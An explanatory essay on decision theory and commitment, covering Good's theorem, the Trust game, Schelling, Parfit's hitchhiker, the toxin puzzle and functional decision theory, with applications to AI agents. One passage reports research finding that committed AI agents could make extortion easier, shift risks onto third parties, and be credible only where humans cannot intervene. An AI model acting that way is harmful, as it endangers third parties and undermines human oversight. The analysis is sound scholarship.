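# Consistency, credible commitment and changing one's mind in AI agents

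## Changing your mind and keeping your word

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that chooses between actions to pursue a goal, such as a person, a firm, a government or a computer program. According to theories of rational choice, an agent should change its mind when it learns something. This is called belief revision, and it means changing what the agent holds true, or how confident it is, in response to evidence or argument. Agents also make commitments, which are restrictions they place on their own later choices by promise, plan, contract or design. Others rely on these commitments when they make their own plans.

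Changing your mind and keeping your word are usually compatible, but they conflict when an agent has committed to an action, others have relied on that commitment, and the agent then comes to prefer something else. Economists and game theorists have studied this conflict since the 1950s. It now also concerns the people who build and use AI agents, programs that negotiate, buy or schedule on someone's behalf. Whether such an agent should stay free to reconsider depends a good deal on whether anyone else is reacting to that freedom.

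### Deciding alone

An agent has to choose between two options, and its payoff depends only on its choice and on facts that nobody controls. Option A has a payoff of 10 in one state of the world and 0 in another, and the two states are equally likely. Option B has a payoff of 6 in either state. With no further information, the agent chooses B, because A's expected payoff (the average over the states, weighted by their probabilities) is only 5. If it can find out the state before choosing, it takes A in the good state and B in the bad one, and averages 8. The information raises its expected payoff by 2, but only because the agent can still switch to A. If it had committed to B beforehand, it would get 6 whatever it learned.

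The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that, in general, free evidence never lowers the expected payoff of an agent deciding alone. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out the proof step by step. The agent gives each hypothesis Hᵢ about the world a probability P(Hᵢ), and option j pays uᵢⱼ if Hᵢ is true. An observation can have several results, Eₖ. Write S(j, k) for Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) P(Eₖ | Hᵢ) uᵢⱼ, the part of option j's expected payoff that comes from cases where the result is Eₖ. An agent that chooses without looking must take the same option for every result, so it gets maxⱼ Σₖ S(j, k). An agent that looks first can take the best option for each result, so it gets Σₖ maxⱼ S(j, k). This payoff is never lower, because an agent that looks can still take the same option every time. In the example, the parts are 5 and 0 for A, and 3 and 3 for B. The agent that doesn't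 look gets 6, the larger of 5 + 0 and 3 + 3, while the agent that looks gets 5 + 3 = 8.

Evidence can help even when it is imperfect. If a forecast is right 80% of the time, A is worth 8 after a favourable forecast and 2 after an unfavourable one, and an agent that follows the forecast averages 7. If the forecast is right only 55% of the time, A is worth at most 5.5, so the agent ignores the forecast and still gets 6. However, the guarantee applies only to averages. With the more accurate forecast, there is a 10% chance that the agent chooses A because of a false favourable forecast and gets nothing.

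Torsell finds arguments closely related to Good's in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and in a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson. In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow paraphrase Good's theorem as advice to look before you leap if looking is free, meaning that it takes no money or time and misses no opportunities. They deny that even this is a platitude, and they give two counterexamples. One is an unmarked clock whose single hand can point in any of 60 directions, which a person can judge at a glance only to within one step. If the hand points at 53, the glance leaves 52, 53 and 54 open, and two of those are even. A bet on "even" that costs 60 cents and pays a dollar then looks attractive, but it is certain to lose. If the hand points at an even number, the glance misleads in the same way towards "odd", so a person who knows all this does better not to look. The other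 counterexample concerns people who dislike risk in a way that standard decision theory forbids.

Both cases break assumptions that Good needed, namely that an observer learns exactly which of several exclusive results has occurred and that a rational agent maximises expected payoff. They limit the theorem, but it still applies to ordinary decisions that an agent makes alone. The theorem also requires that making the observation does not affect the events on which the payoff depends. Ahmed and Salow mention this condition only briefly, but it matters more for agents that deal with others.

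### When others respond

Other people's choices are events of that kind. A supplier who knows that a customer will wait and see may offer different terms from the start. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2014) points to games where moving first is an advantage and the player who moves second is hurt by seeing the first move. The paper proves that in almost any game, unless one restricts in advance how the game may change, some small change gives a player more information and leaves that player worse off.

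The freedom to choose late can do the same damage, as a game with four outcomes shows. This version comes from *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for cooperation between language models. An investor has already put $1 into a trustee's business and must decide whether to add another $4. The business multiplies the total by four. The trustee, who does not see the investor's decision, either splits the proceeds equally or keeps them. The investor cooperates by adding the money, and the trustee cooperates by sharing the proceeds. The other choices count as defecting. Each cell lists the investor's payoff first.

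| | Trustee shares | Trustee keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Investor adds $4 | 10, 10 | 0, 20 |
| Investor holds back | 6, 2 | 4, 4 |

The trustee always earns more by keeping the money, ending with 20 instead of 10 if the investor invests and 4 instead of 2 if not. The investor can work this out, expects nothing back, and doesn't invest, so both end with 4. This is the game's only equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy, although both players would prefer 10 each.

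If the trustee binds itself to share, and the investor can see this, the investor gets $10 by adding the $4 and $6 by holding it back. The investor therefore adds it, and the trustee gets $10, which is $6 more than it would get without the commitment. The trustee gives up the option of keeping all $20, but it could not have gotten that amount anyway, because an investor who foresees that the trustee will keep the money does not pay in.

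One-sided commitment can resolve Trust, but only if the trustee makes it. If the investor commits to adding the money and the trustee stays free, the trustee keeps everything and the investor gets 0. Tewolde and colleagues list one-sided commitment among the devices that cannot resolve their games, arguing that defecting remains the better action whatever the other side does. That is correct for the Prisoner's Dilemma, where a player locked into cooperating will be exploited. On their own payoffs, it is wrong for Trust when the trustee commits, because the investor, unlike the trustee, prefers to cooperate with a cooperator.

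Whether the investor can see the commitment also matters. Let q be the probability the investor assigns to the trustee sharing. Adding the money is worth 10q to the investor and holding back is worth 6q + 4(1 − q), so the investor adds the money once q passes one half. A trustee that has committed to sharing but failed to convince the investor gets 2, less than the 4 it would have had without committing.

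### What makes a promise believable

A promise or threat is credible when others have good reason to expect the agent to carry it out. In Trust, a trustee with no means of binding itself can announce that it will share, but this is cheap talk, a statement that costs nothing to make and binds nobody. A trustee that means to keep the money would make the same announcement, so the investor learns nothing from it.

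Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, reject both the view that cheap talk generally leads to good outcomes and the view that it is never credible. It works, for example, when two friends have lost each other in a station and want to meet. If one texts "north entrance", the other has good reason to believe it, because the sender gains nothing by being somewhere else. In Trust, by contrast, the trustee profits from being believed and then doing the opposite.

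Threats raise the same problem more sharply. Suppose a blackmailer threatens an act that would hurt both sides, and the target believes the threat and pays. This can be an equilibrium, because neither side gains by changing its strategy alone. Yet if the target refused, the blackmailer would have no reason to go ahead. Game theorists therefore often apply a stricter test, subgame perfect equilibrium, which requires the strategies to form an equilibrium from every decision point onward, including points that play never reaches. The blackmailer's strategy fails this test because it calls for carrying out the threat after a refusal.

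The Effective Altruism Foundation's research agenda on cooperation and conflict among advanced AI systems describes how an agent can make its commitments credible. It can deal with the same partners repeatedly and make good on its claims each time, or it can remove the option of backing down or make that option less attractive. The agenda also discusses the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and neither gets anything if the other refuses. A purely self-interested responder would accept any positive offer, but people typically refuse unfair ones, even though they then get nothing. Some of their threats are therefore credible even though a purely self-interested agent would not carry them out.

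The economist Thomas Schelling made removing one's own options a subject of study. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956), which became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), says that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". In one of its examples, a buyer wants to pay $16,000 for a house that the buyer values at $20,000. Saying "not a cent more" achieves little, since the seller knows what the house is worth to the buyer. But if the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party and will forfeit $5,000 for paying above $16,000, any higher price would cost the buyer more than $21,000 in total. That is more than the house is worth to the buyer, who can now make the refusal believable by showing the seller the contract.

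Schelling points out that this can easily fail. The seller could offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet. If the seller never learns of the bet, the buyer has given up flexibility for nothing. And if the seller has meanwhile made a similar bet on $19,000, there is no sale.

A promise can benefit both sides, whereas in bargaining over a price, what one side gains by binding itself the other side loses. Schelling's example is the "right" of a corporation to be sued. Nobody would lend a corporation money or sign a contract with it if it couldn't be sued, so this right amounts to the power to make a promise. The trustee in the Trust game lacks this power. A kidnapper who would like to free a prisoner may be stuck for the same reason, if the prisoner has no way to commit to silence.

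### Senses of consistency

People use "consistency" for several different properties of an agent, and evidence for one is easy to mistake for evidence for another.

Coherence concerns beliefs and preferences at a single time. An agent that thinks rain 70 per cent likely and dry weather 50 per cent likely is incoherent. Good's proof assumes a coherent agent. A trustee can also be coherent and still keep the money, because when it chooses, keeping the money leaves it with 20 rather than 10.

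Tests of language models often check whether a model gives similar answers to similar questions, such as the same question worded two ways. A model that answers "I would share" to every wording is consistent in what it says, but that doesn't show what it will do with the proceeds.

Repeating an action is also different from keeping a promise. A trustee that promises to share the money in each of twenty games but keeps it every time is acting consistently while breaking its word twenty times.

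Follow-through means doing what one said one would do. Others need it in order to rely on an agent, and it may require the agent to vary its behaviour. For example, a trustee that promised to share only in profitable years keeps the promise by sharing in some years and not in others. To measure follow-through, an observer needs a record of what the agent announced as well as what it did, because a record of actions alone, however long, doesn't show whether the agent kept its word.

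### Revising a belief and abandoning a commitment

A forecast is a claim about the world, while a promise restricts what the promiser will do. An adviser who drops a forecast because of new evidence breaks no promise, and clinging to it for the sake of consistency would mean ignoring the evidence. Suppose an agent promises to deliver goods on Friday and learns on Wednesday that delivery will cost twice what it expected. It should revise its cost estimate at once, but the promise still binds it, and it can keep the promise without pretending that the cost is unchanged. An agent can also abandon a commitment without revising any belief. For example, a trustee that meant from the start to keep the money learns nothing between its promise and its breach.

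An agent can also legitimately get out of a promise if the other party releases it. Schelling distinguishes promises, which an agent makes to the other party in the bargain, from commitments like the buyer's, which work only if the other party can't undo them. A customer who no longer needs the goods on Friday can release the supplier from the promise.

When no release is available, an agent that binds itself can no longer act on what it learns, which is the loss that Good's theorem brings out. In the first example this loss was 2, while in Trust the gain from binding was 6. A single decision may involve both. Suppose that sharing will, with probability p, make the trustee lose a further amount L that it could have avoided by keeping the money. A visible binding promise is then worth 10 − pL to the trustee, against 4 without one, so it should bind itself as long as pL is below 6. However,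 it has to estimate p and L before the evidence is in.

Commitments by AI agents can also harm third parties. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) regard the ability to commit as a natural remedy for distrust between agents, and they hold that using it carefully generally strengthens an agent. But an agent that can make credible promises may also be able to make credible threats, which makes extortion easier, and it can use a commitment to push risks onto others. They add that such commitments may be credible only to the extent that humans cannot intervene, so anyone who wants a firm commitment has a reason to delegate more to the agent.

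## Parfit's hitchhiker and the promise that no longer pays

Schelling's house buyer makes a refusal believable by placing a bet that changes the buyer's later incentives. In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) imagines a traveller who has no such device. The traveller's car breaks down in a desert at midnight, and the driver of the only other car could take them home. The traveller offers the driver a large reward but can only pay it on arrival. The traveller cannot lie convincingly, because a blush or a tone of voice always gives the lie away, and they never do anything they believe will be worse for themselves. Paying will be worse for them once they are home, so they know they won't pay. The driver can tell, so the traveller spends the night in the desert.

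Parfit argues that the traveller can't simply decide to keep the promise, even though that decision would get them home, because people can't decide to do what they know they won't do. The traveller would have to become trustworthy, which means being ready to keep promises even when doing so leaves them worse off.

Later versions have higher stakes. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) describe a dying traveller. The fare is $1,000, being left behind is as bad as losing $1,000,000, and the driver detects lies with 99% accuracy. In *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, Yudkowsky makes the driver Paul Ekman, a psychologist known for his work on facial expressions. Ekman asks whether the traveller can honestly say that they will pay, because he doesn't want to have to go to court for the money.

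### What a disposition to pay is worth

A payer is a traveller who will pay on arrival, and a refuser is one who won't. The driver correctly predicts whether a traveller will pay with probability q. A payer is picked up with probability q, gains $1,000,000 and hands over $1,000, so a payer's expected gain is $999,000q. The driver picks up a refuser only by mistake, with probability 1 − q, so a refuser's expected gain is $1,000,000(1 − q). Payers do better when 999,000q > 1,000,000(1 − q), which holds when q is above about 0.50025.

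| Driver's accuracy (q) | Payer expects | Refuser expects |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | $499,500 | $500,000 |
| 0.70 | $699,300 | $300,000 |
| 0.99 | $989,010 | $10,000 |

The driver therefore needs to be only slightly more accurate than a coin toss. Wapner (2024) reports estimates that current lie detection is 70 to 80% accurate, far above the threshold. The threshold is low because rescue is worth a thousand times the fare. For a ride worth V and a fare of c, the threshold is V/(2V − c). If the ride were worth only $1,500 at the same fare, the driver would have to be right more than 75% of the time.

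Using a single figure for accuracy assumes that the driver misjudges payers and refusers equally often. If the driver is generally trusting, the result depends on how much more often the driver believes payers than refusers. If the driver believes 99% of payers and 98% of refusers, payers still do better on average, with $989,010 compared with $980,000 for refusers.

These figures compare dispositions that a traveller might bring to the desert, but they don't settle what to do in town. By then the rescue is over, and paying costs $1,000 however well the driver reads faces. The two standard theories of rational choice both favour keeping the money. According to causal decision theory, an agent should choose the act that causes the best results, and paying can't cause a rescue that has already happened. According to evidential decision theory, an agent should choose the act that it would be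 most pleased to learn it had chosen, and for a traveller already in town, learning that they had paid would bring no good news. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that followers of either theory who can foresee this choice cannot honestly promise to pay, so the driver leaves them to die.

### A reward for intending

*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) presents a similar problem without a driver. An eccentric billionaire shows someone a vial of toxin that causes a day of painful illness but no lasting harm. The billionaire will pay $1 million tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, the person intends to drink the toxin tomorrow afternoon. A reliable brain scanner checks for the intention. The person doesn't have to drink the toxin to get the money. It arrives hours before the time for drinking, and they are free to change their mind once they have it.

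The person would happily accept a day's illness for a million dollars. But by the afternoon the money will either be in the bank or not, and drinking won't change that. Someone who foresees this expects not to drink, and so doesn't intend to. Planning to form the intention tonight and drop it in the morning doesn't help, because a person with that plan doesn't intend to drink either. The contract also forbids hypnosis, deliberate forgetting, and outside incentives of the kind Schelling described, such as a legal agreement to give everything one owns to a hated political party if one fails to drink.

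Kavka explains this by treating intentions as dispositions to act, based on reasons for the act, rather than as orders people can give themselves. Here the person has a strong reason to intend to drink but no reason to drink. Similarly, Kavka says, people can't believe something just because believing it would be useful.

Many people would also pay the driver for a moral reason, which is that the driver provided a service because of a promise. In the toxin puzzle, nobody is worse off if the agent pours the toxin away. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that this moral reason affects people's intuitions. They compare the hitchhiker's case with a puzzle in which a predictor has put $1,000,000 in a transparent box only if it expected the agent to see the box full and still leave a further $1,000 untouched. The stakes and structure are the same in both cases, yet some philosophers who would pay the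 driver would also take the extra $1,000.

Levy (2009), in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, identifies three ways to show that the person can win the million: show directly that intending to drink is possible, show that drinking is possible, or show that drinking is rational. Levy considers the last the most popular among philosophers. It is also the one that matters for promises, because an agent that thinks it rational to follow through can sincerely say that it will.

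### Defences of following through

David Gauthier defended following through in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), with a theory called constrained maximization. A straightforward maximizer always takes the act with the best expected result. A constrained maximizer cooperates with others who have the same disposition, even when it could gain more by cheating them. Gauthier argued that people are too "translucent" to hide their intentions reliably, so others will keep straightforward maximizers out of profitable agreements. He concluded that it is rational both to be a constrained maximizer and to act as one, so on this view the traveller should pay.

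The same reasoning supports carrying out threats. MacIntosh, in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, describes a leader who wants to minimise harm and can make a nuclear attack less likely only by sincerely intending to retaliate. If the attack comes anyway, retaliating only adds to the harm. On Gauthier's original view, the leader should still retaliate because forming the intention was rational. Some critics took this as a refutation of the view.

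Gauthier's *Assure and Threaten* (1994) adopted a stricter test. Under this test, it is rational for an agent to form an intention only if it expects to be better off carrying it out than if it had never formed it. When the time comes, the agent should follow through as long as this still holds. The traveller passes, because paying leaves the traveller $999,000 better off than never promising and staying in the desert. The person who drinks the toxin also passes, ending up with a million dollars and a day's illness. The leader fails, because retaliating after an attack is worse than never having intended to.

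The stricter test also excludes some useful agreements. In MacIntosh's example, a partner will make its cooperation 80% likely, but only if the agent makes its own certain. Suppose the agent gets 3 from mutual cooperation, 1 from mutual defection and 0 from cooperating with a defector. The agreement is worth 2.4 to the agent on average, against 1 without it. But if the partner defects, an agent that keeps the agreement gets 0, which is less than the 1 it would have had without agreeing. Under the stricter test, the agent therefore cannot rationally make the agreement. Gauthier accepts this result.

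Edward McClennen's theory of resolute choice (1990) distinguishes three kinds of planner. A myopic planner considers only its present preferences, so it plans tonight to drink the toxin but doesn't drink it tomorrow. A sophisticated planner foresees its later preferences and rejects any plan that it won't carry out, so it never gets the million. A resolute planner adopts the plan with the best overall result and carries it out. Andreou, in *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, describes resoluteness as a willingness to stick to a plan even when it conflicts with one's current preferences. Andreou points out that if rational agents can be resolute, they may not need burdensome devices for binding themselves, except to make up for irrational lapses.

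Richard Holton describes a resolution as an intention that someone forms in order to hold out against inclinations they expect to have later, and his account relies on their not reopening the question. In *The Normative Power of Resolutions*, Sun gives the example of a person who resolves to watch one episode of a television series and then work. The episode ends on a cliffhanger, and the person now thinks it best to watch another. Sun suggests, as a rule of thumb, that people shouldn't reconsider a resolution because of the circumstances they made it to withstand. The traveller in town is in a similar position. They expected to think that paying would now gain them nothing, so that thought is no reason to reconsider.

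The comparison with temptation has a weakness, though. Someone who watches three more episodes will probably regret it in the morning, but a traveller who keeps the $1,000 has no self-interested reason to regret it, and neither does someone who collects the million and pours the toxin away. Both preferred that outcome from the start and will go on preferring it.

Functional decision theory gives a different reason to pay. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an agent should regard its choice as the output of its decision procedure, and ask which output would lead to the best result. They compare an agent and an accurate predictor to two calculators doing the same sum. Neither calculator affects the other, but it would be strange to imagine only one of them giving a different answer. Academian and Heighn apply this idea to the desert case in *Parfit's Hitchhiker*. While talking to the driver, the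 traveller is already predicting whether they will pay in town, and the driver reads that prediction in the traveller's face. If the traveller's decision procedure leads to paying, then the traveller predicted that they would pay, and the driver believed it.

When a traveller who follows this theory imagines keeping the $1,000, they also imagine that the driver probably predicted this and drove off. They therefore compare paying, worth $989,010, with refusing, worth $10,000, rather than losing $1,000 with losing nothing. These values are the same in town as in the desert, so the traveller pays. An updateless agent also pays, because it follows the policy that looked best before it received its later observations.

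Yudkowsky and Soares point out that followers of the standard theories would gladly bind themselves to pay if they could. They argue that if it is rational to bind oneself, it is also rational to behave as though one had, which saves the effort or expense of doing it. But their theory requires an agent to work out what would have happened if a fixed procedure had given a different output. They have no general method for this, and they say a related problem, finding out what depends on an agent's procedure, is perhaps the theory's largest open problem.

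### Useful dispositions and irrational acts

Parfit agrees that the traveller would do well to become trustworthy, but denies that this makes it rational to pay. In one of his examples, a robber threatens to shoot a householder's children one by one unless the householder opens the safe. Giving in is also dangerous, because the robber may kill the family to get rid of witnesses. The householder takes a drug that causes temporary insanity. Threats are now useless, and the robber can only flee. Parfit calls this "rational irrationality", because it was rational to take the drug, but what the householder does under its influence is still irrational.

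Gauthier replied that the crazy behaviour is itself useful, because it convinces the robber. In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit therefore changes the example so that the robber sees the householder take the drug and knows what it does. The householder then burns a manuscript out of a wish to preserve it. This does no good, but on Gauthier's view it is rational because it results from an advantageous disposition. Parfit finds that very hard to believe. Taking the drug works because of the state of mind it puts the householder in, and the acts that follow are unwelcome side effects.

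Parfit aims another example at Gauthier's later test. One of two people on an island has a bomb and uses threats to make the other work. The other becomes a "threat-ignorer", who always ignores threats. Since both people are easy to read, this should make threats pointless. But in a momentary lapse, the person with the bomb threatens to blow them both up unless the threat-ignorer hands over a coconut. Gauthier originally accepted that it would be rational to refuse and die. On his later test, the threat-ignorer can give up the coconut, because the disposition to ignore threats has turned out to be disastrous.

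Parfit adds that the same disposition saved the threat-ignorer's life some time ago. It has still made their life better on balance, so according to the test they should refuse and die, even if a rescue party has just landed on the beach. Gauthier could avoid this by asking whether the disposition is worth having now. But then the traveller in town can keep the money, since being trustworthy stopped being useful when the ride ended. This dilemma is serious for Gauthier, because a test that requires the traveller to pay also seems to require the threat-ignorer to die rather than give up a coconut.

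Yudkowsky and Soares accept a verdict much like the one Gauthier gave up. In their example, a blackmailer can start a program that will publish a secret, costing the blackmailer and the victim $1,000,000 each, unless the victim pays $1,000. The blackmailer starts the program and sends a letter demanding the money only after predicting that the victim will pay. An agent following functional decision theory refuses, even after receiving the letter. If the blackmailer wrongly expects payment 0.09% of the time, a policy of refusing costs $900 on average, while an agent that always pays will always receive a letter and lose $1,000. Above an error rate of 0.1%, paying is the better policy. (The paper says the agent pays at a rate of 0.011%, which doesn't fit its own figures and is presumably a slip for 0.11%.) Below that rate, an agent that receives a letter by mistake knowingly loses $1,000,000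 to avoid paying $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares defend this because such agents do better overall. Parfit's objection is that the benefits of being such an agent don't make this particular act rational.

Levy makes a similar argument about the toxin. Gauthier compares two courses of action, intending to drink and then drinking, or doing neither, and the first is clearly better. Levy considers a third, which is to form the intention, collect the money and then change one's mind. Gauthier answers that nobody can plan this, since a person who plans to change their mind never had the intention. This reply doesn't answer Levy's main objection. Gauthier judges a course by comparing its outcome with that of the alternative. By the same standard, one should judge drinking by comparing it with not drinking, and the only difference between them is a day's illness. People may do better in the long run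 by sticking to good plans, but a good plan can still contain an irrational step.

Levy also denies that the intention is a binding promise to oneself. The intention's purpose was to get the money, which has already arrived, so any remaining obligation is practical and the illness outweighs it. This is a difficulty for Sun, who argues that a resolution, much like a promise, gives a person an additional reason to act. Even if Sun is right, that reason has to be strong enough to justify a day of pain. Levy agrees that promises to other people create obligations, so one can accept Levy's argument and still hold that past choices sometimes bind.

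MacIntosh raises a further problem for Gauthier. Once the driver has delivered the traveller, the traveller does best by becoming disposed to refuse payment. If rational agents act on whichever disposition it is now best to have, the traveller will switch, and a driver who foresees this will leave them behind. MacIntosh's solution is for the traveller to come to care more about keeping promises than about $1,000, so that paying gets them what they want. This makes the promise believable without requiring a rational plan to include an irrational act, but it works only for an agent that can change its own aims and won't change them back once in town.

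### Judging the act, the plan or the disposition

The two sides agree on the figures. They disagree about which comparison decides whether it is rational to pay.

| What one compares | Paying | Not paying | Views that rely on this comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| The act, once in town | −$1,000 | $0 | Standard self-interest theory |
| The plan, compared with never promising | $999,000 | $0 | Gauthier's later test, resolute choice |
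| The disposition or policy, with a driver who is right 99% of the time | $989,010 | $10,000 | Constrained maximization, functional decision theory |

Andreou suggests that the conflict arises from judging acts in one way and ways of deliberating in another. Judging both as wholes, or both as they unfold through time, gives a single answer. What a person is doing also usually extends beyond the present moment. A traveller at a cash machine is giving away $1,000, but is also completing the purchase of a ride.

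The dispute may make little difference in the desert, since, as Parfit points out, the standard self-interest theory also advises the traveller to become trustworthy if they can. It matters if people can't acquire a disposition while believing that it would be irrational to act on it. Kavka thinks this is true of intentions. If so, Parfit's traveller might first have to be persuaded of something like Gauthier's view. Parfit replies that the usefulness of a belief is no evidence that it is true. If a demon rewarded people for believing that rational acts require a pink bow tie, the belief would be useful but still false.

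This reply is convincing against any argument that each act is rational because the disposition behind it is beneficial. It is less decisive against functional decision theory, which rejects the comparison between losing $1,000 and losing nothing because that comparison treats the driver's reading of the traveller as fixed. Whether treating it as fixed is a mistake depends on an account of alternative outcomes that Yudkowsky and Soares have yet to supply. The driver only needs to know whether the traveller will pay, not whether the traveller considers paying rational.

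### A plan based on a mistake

Suppose the traveller promises $1,000, believing they are dying far from help, then learns on arrival that the town was ten minutes' walk away and the ride was worth only $50. On Gauthier's original view, the traveller should still pay because, given what they believed, it was reasonable to become someone who would pay. On the later test, they may keep the money, since paying would leave them $950 worse off than if they had never promised. But if the ride was worth $5,000, they should pay even if they were badly wrong about its value, because they would still be $4,000 ahead.

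Levy sets out a narrower principle on behalf of those who defend following through. If it was rational to intend an act in the circumstances the agent expected, it is rational to perform the act if those circumstances arise. This principle doesn't show that it is rational for a traveller who was wrong about the distance to pay, whether the ride was worth $50 or $5,000. Sun would also allow the traveller to reconsider. In the television example, it is fine to watch another episode after learning that the work is not due as soon as one thought, because the resolution wasn't meant to guard against such a discovery. After reconsidering, the traveller may still decide to pay.

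Functional decision theory has no special rule for mistakes. The traveller should ask which policy does best with this driver, including what to do after such a discovery. If the driver takes only people who would pay regardless, a traveller who would make an exception risks losing $1,000,000 to save $1,000 in a rare case. If the driver would accept the exception, the traveller can make it and keep the $1,000.

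On the standard self-interest theory, the traveller's mistake about the distance makes no difference, because paying brings them nothing either way. Parfit still allows that it may be rational to keep a promise even when doing so is worse for the person who keeps it. He denies only that the benefits of being trustworthy prove this. If the traveller still has a reason to pay, it comes from the promise and from what the driver did in return. A driver who knew how close the town was and kept quiet would have a much weaker claim to the money.

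## What others infer when an agent changes its mind

Most people deciding whether to rely on an agent can't read its intentions the way the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker case reads the traveller's face, so they go by what it has done before, including the times it changed its mind. They may take a change of mind as a sign that nobody can plan around the agent, or that the agent listens to evidence. Philosophers have defended both interpretations.

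### Paying twice for the same banana

Doody (2019), in *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality*, starts with someone who pays a nickel to swap a banana for an apple, then pays another nickel to swap back. They end up with their original banana and ten cents less. This looks irrational, but it is hard to say where the mistake lies. If they preferred the apple by more than a nickel at the first swap, and the banana by more than a nickel at the second, each trade gave them what they wanted at the time.

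The case is awkward for time-slice rationality, the view that requirements of rationality apply to people only at a moment and never across time. Hedden's *Time-Slice Rationality* argues that being rational means thinking sensibly given one's perspective, which consists of one's present state of mind. What a person thought last week matters only if it has left a trace in their mind, such as a memory. Hedden also imagines a machine that scans a woman in New York, vaporizes her body and builds exact duplicates in Los Angeles and San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether either duplicate is the same person as the original, but a duplicate's evidence is all one needs to know to work out what it ought to believe. Hedden concludes that people's own past and future selves have no more authority over them than other people do.

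Hedden can still fault some fickle people, such as the paper's physicist, who adopts a new interpretation of quantum mechanics four times in one day without learning anything. Hedden holds that a body of evidence supports only one response, so at most one of the four beliefs was reasonable when the physicist held it. Hedden can't fault the banana swaps this way, because he accepts that reason doesn't tell people which flavour of ice cream to prefer, and the same presumably goes for fruit. If two people had made one swap each, they would simply have had different tastes, and Hedden treats one person at two moments the same way.

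Some philosophers conclude that some rational requirements do apply across time. *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) argues for at least one, a requirement to fill in the details of one's partial plans. Defenders of resolute choice would add that one has a reason to stick to those plans. Doody takes no side and aims to explain why some sequences of choices look irrational even if Hedden is right.

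### Two game shows

In Doody's Generous Game Show, a contestant knows that box A contains a skiing holiday and box B a beach holiday. In the first round, they put a $50 voucher in one of the boxes. Moments later, in the second round, they choose a box to take home. The contestant slightly prefers the beach and puts the voucher in box B. Then they think about how much fun skiing would be, change their mind and take box A, leaving the $50 behind.

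Putting the voucher in box B was reasonable as long as a change of preference didn't seem too likely. Suppose the contestant will take whichever holiday they prefer in the second round, and let p be the probability they assign in the first round to preferring skiing by then. If $50 is worth the same to them on either holiday, the voucher is worth (1 − p) × $50 on average in box B and p × $50 in box A. So box B is at least as good a choice if p is at most one half. With a 20% chance of a switch, for example, the voucher is worth $40 on average in box B and $10 in box A. Taking box A later was also reasonable if the contestant by then valued skiing at over $50 more than the other holiday.

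The Gamble Game Show has the same structure. This contestant prefers a ranch holiday to a cruise throughout, but doesn't know which box holds which. Everyone knows that the host rolled a die and put the ranch holiday in box A only if it came up six. The contestant puts the voucher in box B, which has a five in six chance of holding the ranch holiday. The contestant then learns that the die came up six, so takes box A and loses the $50.

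Both contestants made a sensible bet and lost, yet Doody expects readers to find only the first one irrational. A broken intention doesn't explain the difference, since the first contestant may only have predicted that they would want the beach. The fact that this contestant was wrong about themselves isn't enough to explain it either, because people don't obviously control what they will want later.

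Doody answers that only the first contestant could have hidden the loss. If they had taken box B, they would have looked just like someone whose preference never changed. The second contestant can't hide the loss, because the audience knows the odds and can see where the prizes are. According to Doody, people want to be able to tell a flattering but plausible story about themselves. This gives the first contestant a reason to take box B. If that reason outweighs the appeal of skiing, taking box A is a mistake at that moment, and explaining why doesn't require a rule that applies across time.

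The explanation also fits more ordinary cases. Someone rents a suit to impress a guest at a party and then learns that the guest isn't coming. They may feel some pressure to wear it anyway, since people wear suits to parties and wearing it would hide the fact that the money was wasted. A camper who rents an expensive raincoat and gets a sunny day feels no pressure to wear it, because wearing it wouldn't hide the waste.

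### Why people want a steady record

Doody traces this desire to cooperation. People work together by predicting each other from limited evidence, and someone whose choices keep shifting is hard to predict and so makes a poor teammate. Losing a bet also looks bad, even if the bet was reasonable, because others can't easily check the reasoning behind it. Losing a bet about one's own preferences looks worst, because if a person can't predict what they will want, others are unlikely to manage it. Doody suggests that social evolution has turned this practical concern into a desire that people feel even when nobody is watching, much as they like sweet things without thinking about calories.

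Some reversals don't draw this judgment. Doody borrows a case from Jean-Paul Sartre, in which a student torn between fighting the Nazis and caring for a sick mother joins the army, finishes training and then goes home. The student would have done better to stay home from the start, but few people would call the reversal irrational. The stakes are so high that a consistent life story hardly matters by comparison. Months also passed before the student changed course, whereas the game show contestant did so within moments and could presumably have picked a box and stuck to it. The decision may also change who the student is, and therefore whose opinions the student cares about.

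The desire Doody describes makes a steady record less informative than it looks. If contestants care enough about appearances, those who have come to prefer skiing will take the beach holiday along with those who haven't, so an observer learns little about what any of them want. But a partner who only needs to know which box a contestant will take can still rely on that contestant, just as the driver in the desert doesn't need to know why the traveller will pay.

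Frequent changes of mind can also count against a person because they suggest that the person is unreliable on the question. Woodard's *A Puzzle About Fickleness* compares two history enthusiasts with the same evidence about how the pilot Amelia Earhart died. Tom reconsiders it and changes his mind once in a month, while Fran does so every day. Hedden's principle that evidence supports only one response can't explain why Fran seems worse, because if the evidence is evenly balanced, both should have suspended judgment all along. Woodard argues that each reversal gives Fran more reason to think she is unreliable on this question and won't hold her present view for long. After enough reversals, she should stop reconsidering and suspend judgment. A single change gives Tom no such reason, since people often take more care the second time. Even frequent changes can be reasonable if the evidence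 is complicated and the person keeps noticing something new in it.

### Admitting an error at a cost

Doody explains why people hide their reversals, and Shields, in *On the value of changing your mind*, explains why others should value reversals made openly. A public relations expert defending a company and a scientist seeking the truth will both offer arguments and evidence, so they can look alike from outside. But only the scientist might change their mind in response to new evidence, so an opponent who keeps sending evidence to the public relations expert is wasting time.

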